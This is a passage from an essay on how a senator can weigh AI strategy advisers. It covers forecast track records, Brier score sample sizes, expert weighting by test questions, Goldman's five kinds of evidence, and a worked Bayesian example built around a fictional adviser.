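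Even 384 questions may not be enough to detect a true difference of 0.02, because the observed difference will be smaller than the true one about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. The last column of the table gives the number of questions needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

| Difference in average Brier score | Size of constant error that would cause it | Questions needed if the observed difference is this large | Questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference this large |
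|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14 percentage points | 384 | 785 |
| 0.05 | 22 percentage points | 62 | 126 |
| 0.10 | 32 percentage points | 16 | 32 |

The questions must also be independent, but questions about several AI benchmarks usually are not. If a record consists of groups of ten related questions, and score differences have a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 3.7 (1 + 9 × 0.3), from 384 to about 1,420.

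Few AI leaders have made even 62 forecasts that anyone could score, and most of those are about capabilities. Forecasters in the American intelligence tournament answered an average of 121 questions each, enough to confirm a difference of about 0.04. Todd had published five formal forecasts that he could check, enough to confirm only a difference of about 0.18 or more.

But a senator doesn't need 95 percent confidence to prefer one witness to another. Suppose an adviser has beaten a simple rule by 0.05 over 12 independent questions. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.06 to 0.16, so she may just have been lucky. But if true differences between advisers and the rule are typically about 0.03 in either direction, the chance that she is better than the rule is about 66 percent. That is a reason to listen to her, but her advice should still be checked before anyone follows it.

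### Weighting experts with test questions

Waiting for hundreds of forecasts to come due could take decades. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a faster method, in which organisers give experts test questions from their field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5 percent of the time, below the middle figure half the time, and above the high figure 5 percent of the time.

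On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low figure, nine on each side of the middle figure, and one above the high figure. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert who matches the expected pattern exactly scores 1. An expert with six true values outside the range, three at each end, scores about 0.10, and an expert with ten outside the range, five at each end, scores about 0.0001.

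The method multiplies an expert's calibration score by a second score that is higher for narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true answer by giving very wide ones. The product is the expert's weight in the combined forecast, except that experts with calibration scores below a cut-off get no weight. A famous scientist whose ranges are far too narrow may therefore have no influence on the forecast.

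Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 earlier studies. They used 80 percent of each study's test questions to set the experts' weights and checked the combined forecast on the rest. The weighted forecast did better than a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. It did better because its ranges were narrower, even though it was somewhat less well calibrated than the simple average. Cooke was testing his own method, but most ways of choosing experts have weaker evidence behind them.

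Test questions are useful only if people who do well on them also do well on the real ones, and such questions are harder to write for AI strategy than for engineering. Someone with a good memory for news could say how many of the companies that promised safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit published them on time. It would be better to ask about events in the next few weeks, such as how many senators will vote for an amendment or how much a company will report spending on data centres.

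### Asking experts to predict each other

Some questions won't have answers for decades, so researchers have also scored people on how well they predict what other experts will say. Caviola and Saad (2025) used a version of this in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts. They asked participants when computers capable of subjective experience would first exist, and also asked them to forecast their peers' views. They could check those forecasts as soon as the survey closed.

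Predicting other experts' answers well shows that someone knows what the field believes, and perhaps why, but not that the field is right. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably included too many people who think such computers are likely or important. A participant could therefore have predicted the answers well just by knowing who tends to join surveys like this.

The method can also reward conformity. If organisers pay people for naming the group's median answer, someone with good reasons to disagree will earn more by hiding them. A contest like this about scaling in 2020 would have favoured people who knew that most researchers were sceptical. Amodei could have won only by predicting an opinion he thought was wrong.

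Asking people for both their own view and a prediction of everyone else's reduces the problem. Dražen Prelec, who studies decision-making, and two colleagues used the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to say yes. As a result, "no" is more common than people predicted, which is why Prelec's method selects it.

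If an adviser disagrees with most of her colleagues, a senator can ask her what they think and why she disagrees. If she can describe their reasons accurately, she has probably considered them. This check can't show which side is right, and Prelec's method can also fail if the minority is confidently mistaken.

### Five kinds of evidence open to a non-expert

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead.

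| Evidence | What a senator can ask | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Does each answer the other's objections? | A skilled debater may win with a bad case |
| Agreement from other experts | Who else thinks so? | They may all have copied one person |
| Other experts' assessments, including credentials | Who vouches for this person, and for which skill? | A prize for research doesn't assess strategy |
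| Interests and biases | Who gains if Congress agrees? | A disinterested person may still be wrong |
| Past record | What did this person predict before? | The record may be short or about something else |

Goldman thought a novice's best evidence about an expert might be the expert's track record. Someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly.

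He also explained why the number of experts who agree proves little by itself. If a guru's followers accept whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Suppose one expert's support for a claim has a likelihood ratio of 2. Support from five experts would have a ratio of 32 (2⁵) if they judged the claim independently, but only 2 if four of them copied the first.

Benson-Tilsen proposes that people who hold a view mainly because Yudkowsky holds it should say so. Listeners could then examine Yudkowsky's reasons and stop counting the same opinion many times. He thinks the apparent consensus that AGI will arrive within ten years partly results from this hidden deference. A senator can ask each witness whose work their opinion depends on.

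### Reasons, changes of mind and influence

When readers asked Nanda how to recognise a good strategist, he said he had found few better signs than a good track record of predictions that weren't obvious, or a coherent explanation of events that seems to predict correctly. He thought coherence was more likely to mislead than a track record. He also gave credit to people, such as Chris Olah, whose views about his own field once struck him as ridiculous but later convinced him.

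A senator can use Nanda's last test on a subject they know well, such as Congress. If an adviser says a bill will pass easily and the senator knows that the committee chair will block it, the adviser has shown a weakness in knowledge the advice depends on. A technical mistake would be much harder to catch.

How someone changes their mind is also informative. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large charitable grants, publicly dismissed much of the concern about AI risk, later came to take it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive. Garfinkel counts this in favour of Karnofsky's future judgement. Garfinkel does fairly well by the same standard, since he estimated a 50 percent chance that he would need to correct something in his post and later listed what he would change. A change of mind is less impressive if the person was only following colleagues, so it helps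 to know who changed their mind first.

Advisers can also say in advance what would change their minds, as Christiano did. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. An adviser who expects slow progress could name the event that would prove him wrong. If he can't think of one, the senator has no way to check his view later.

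One reader of Nanda's essay proposed political influence as a sign of strategic skill, with in mind people who reached senior government posts or helped shape limits on chip exports and President Biden's executive order on AI. After Nanda objected, the reader agreed that politicians succeed for many other reasons, but thought influence was a better sign of strategic skill in their advisers.

The distinction between advisers and politicians helps, but an adviser can still persuade a president to adopt a bad policy. Getting a rule adopted is good evidence that someone can predict what officials will accept, but much weaker evidence that they know what the rule will do. To test that knowledge, a senator would have to compare what the adviser said the chip limits would achieve with what happened afterwards. Influential people also tend to have an agenda, as another commenter pointed out, so their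 public statements may not reveal what they expect.

The same reader suggested looking for people who noticed something missing in AI policy or safety research years before it became important. Nanda replied that this amounted to a good forecasting record. The reader agreed, but said that no Brier score would capture it. Forecasting tournaments score answers to questions the organisers have already thought of, so they can miss an adviser who is good at asking the right questions.

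Another reader suggested judging advisers by how clearly they explain things to non-experts. Clear explanations make an adviser's reasons easier to check, but good salespeople also explain things clearly.

### A procedure for a senator

None of these methods is enough alone, but a senator's staff could combine them in a few days. Suppose an adviser named Anna Pell won a prize for her work on language models and now owns shares in a company that tests AI systems. She tells a senator that Congress should require outside testing before release, and that no major AI company would move its research abroad to avoid it.

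1. **Identify the type of statement.** Pell is giving strategic advice. It depends on a capability claim (tests can find dangerous abilities), an impact forecast (delays will cost little) and a conduct forecast (companies will stay). The senator's main worry is that companies will leave, so the staff concentrate on the conduct forecast, for which Pell's prize is little help.

2. **Find comparable past claims.** The staff collect every dated prediction Pell made in the past ten years. Of 40 that they can score, 28 are about what AI would be able to do, and they set those aside. The other 12 are about companies and governments. On these, her average Brier score is 0.05 better than that of a rule that expects everyone to carry on as before. This is mildly encouraging, but 12 questions are too few to rule out luck.

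3. **Allow for interest.** Pell's company would profit from the law, so she has a reason to say that it would do no harm. Considering this along with her record, the senator guesses that she would predict that companies will stay 90 percent of the time if it were true, and 60 percent of the time if it were false. Her statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If she had sold her shares, the senator might have guessed 80 and 40 percent, for a ratio of 2.

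4. **Compare dissenters.** The staff find an economist with no stake in AI who disagrees with Pell. Sarma and colleagues advise finding out whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. Here the difference is about a fact. The economist says that one company has already leased a research building in Canada, which Pell did not know, and the staff confirm it. The senator thinks a company that planned to leave would be twice as likely to do this as one that planned to stay.

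5. **Set the weight.** Before hearing either adviser, the senator had thought it 60 percent likely that the companies would stay, or odds of 3 to 2. Pell's forecast raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. The lease halves them to 9 to 8, or 53 percent. These numbers are rough guesses, but they show the senator that a single checkable fact has outweighed the opinion of a distinguished scientist.

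At 53 percent, the senator shouldn't support a law that works only if Pell is right. The staff could instead draft one that applies to every model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, so that companies couldn't avoid the tests by moving abroad. They should also ask Pell for a probability and a deadline. If she says there is a 90 percent chance that no major company will move its main research abroad within two years of the law taking effect, and Congress passes the law, the next person she advises can score that prediction along with the previous twelve.
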